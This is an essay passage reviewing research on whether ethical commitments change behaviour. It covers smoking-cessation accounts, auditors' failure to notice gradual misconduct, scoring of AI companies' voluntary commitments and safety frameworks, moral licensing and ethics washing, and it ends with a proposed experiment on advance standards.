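Some commitments work because they are expensive to break. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered randomly chosen smokers in the Philippines a six-month savings account. At the end, smokers took a urine test, and account holders who failed lost their savings to charity. Those offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months.

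Unlike most of the others, this experiment measured real behavior over a long period. The account also resembles a release condition with a penalty, since the smokers agreed to an objective test that they couldn't mark themselves. But only 11% of the people offered the account accepted it, and companies may be just as reluctant to sign commitments that could cost them money. A smoker also wants to quit, whereas a company's leaders may no longer want the limit by the time it applies.

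### Noticing gradual change

Vaughan's account of the space shuttle suggests that people accept a large departure from a standard if it arrives in small steps. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested this in four laboratory experiments. Participants acted as auditors who approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. They were more likely to approve inflated estimates when the inflation had grown gradually than when it appeared all at once, at least partly because they failed to notice the gradual change.

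The 2009 paper warrants some caution because Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, including the one on signing, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the misconduct. An independent replication of the 2009 paper would now be stronger evidence than the original.

People can also commit serious misconduct without sliding into it gradually. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found that participants in a bribery game were more likely to commit a seriously corrupt act when the chance came suddenly than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. This is compatible with Gino and Bazerman's finding, because their participants were watching someone else rather than making their own choices. A team may need protection from a single tempting offer as much as from gradual drift.

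A fixed red line should help with drift, but this is an inference from these experiments. Gino and Bazerman didn't test whether auditors given a written limit would catch more of the gradual inflation, though that would be a simple experiment to run.

### Scoring AI companies on their promises

Researchers have also begun to check whether AI companies keep their public promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading companies on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

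The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

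A company can score zero without breaking a promise. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. Scores can also be too high, because it's hard to say what would count as failing to "empower" a safety team, and a company will probably describe its own efforts favorably.

The scores are even weaker evidence on whether the commitments changed anything. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, and may have been testing their models long before the White House asked. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. They recommend that companies publish a report within six months of making a commitment, partly to show whether it led to anything they wouldn't have done otherwise.

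In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what the company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

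That vagueness also weakens any attempt to measure compliance. Wang and colleagues had to decide what would satisfy each promise, and another team could reasonably have decided differently. Stelling and colleagues rated documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly. A score also covers only one point in time, so Google might have scored well on its weapons ban shortly before deleting it.

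### Commitments as a license or as publicity

A commitment could also make behavior worse. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) asked 445 people with managerial experience to make decisions about fictional employees, including their bonuses. Participants gave men larger bonuses than women with equal performance when the company's stated values emphasized merit, but not when they emphasized other things. People who hear that their organization is fair may check their own judgments less carefully. Given what happened to the 2005 hiring study, though, this result also needs a large replication.

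List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found a similar effect in real jobs. They hired more than 1,500 people online for a short task and told some of them that the employer supported a charity. Those workers were more likely to cheat by skipping work they had been paid to do. The researchers attribute this to moral licensing, in which doing something good, or being associated with it, makes people feel entitled to behave worse.

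A general statement of values seems more likely to have this effect than a red line, though neither study tested the difference. Everyone in the company can take some credit for "We put people first" before they have done anything, whereas a red line such as "We do not record a worker's location outside paid hours" gives them nothing to feel good about until they turn down a feature.

Critics often say that companies adopt ethical commitments for publicity, or to persuade governments that laws are unnecessary. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, made this charge in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He was responsible for drafting the group's red lines, which included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. He says that other members objected to calling anything non-negotiable, and that the published guidelines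 described these uses only as "critical concerns".

The charge of cynicism is plausible but hard to prove, because an inexperienced company could write the same vague document. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave are consistent with either explanation. Motives may also matter less than critics suppose. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance may have begun as routine legal text, but it gave the company grounds to cut off a customer in 2025.

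Publicizing a commitment does the most harm when it replaces something better, such as a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Lawmakers who are misled by this may delay legislation. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

### What nobody has tested in a real project

The research gives the most support to enforcing a standard and to fixing the criteria before anyone sees the result. It also suggests independent checks of the outcome and penalties for breaches, though the support for penalties comes mainly from studies of smokers. There is little reason to expect much from a general code that nobody enforces, and the best studies of signatures and moral reminders found no effect.

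The evidence above concerns whether a commitment changes the behavior of the people who make it. Advance standards are also supposed to help other people object, but there is hardly any evidence that they do, beyond individual cases. Nobody has compared objectors who had a specific red line with objectors who didn't. Nor has anyone measured whether a right to refuse leads more people to refuse, or whether managers order fewer overrides when they have to sign them.

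A large company could test whether committing in advance changes behavior by randomly choosing which new projects write ethical standards in their first week. The other projects would follow the company's usual process, and the company would count how many in each group drop or change a harmful feature within two years. Independent reviewers would have to define "harmful" before the projects began and apply the definition without knowing which group a project was in.

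If 10% of ordinary projects dropped such a feature and written standards raised that to 20%, the experiment would need about 200 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only a few companies start that many projects, and they would have to let outsiders publish the result even if the standards had no effect.
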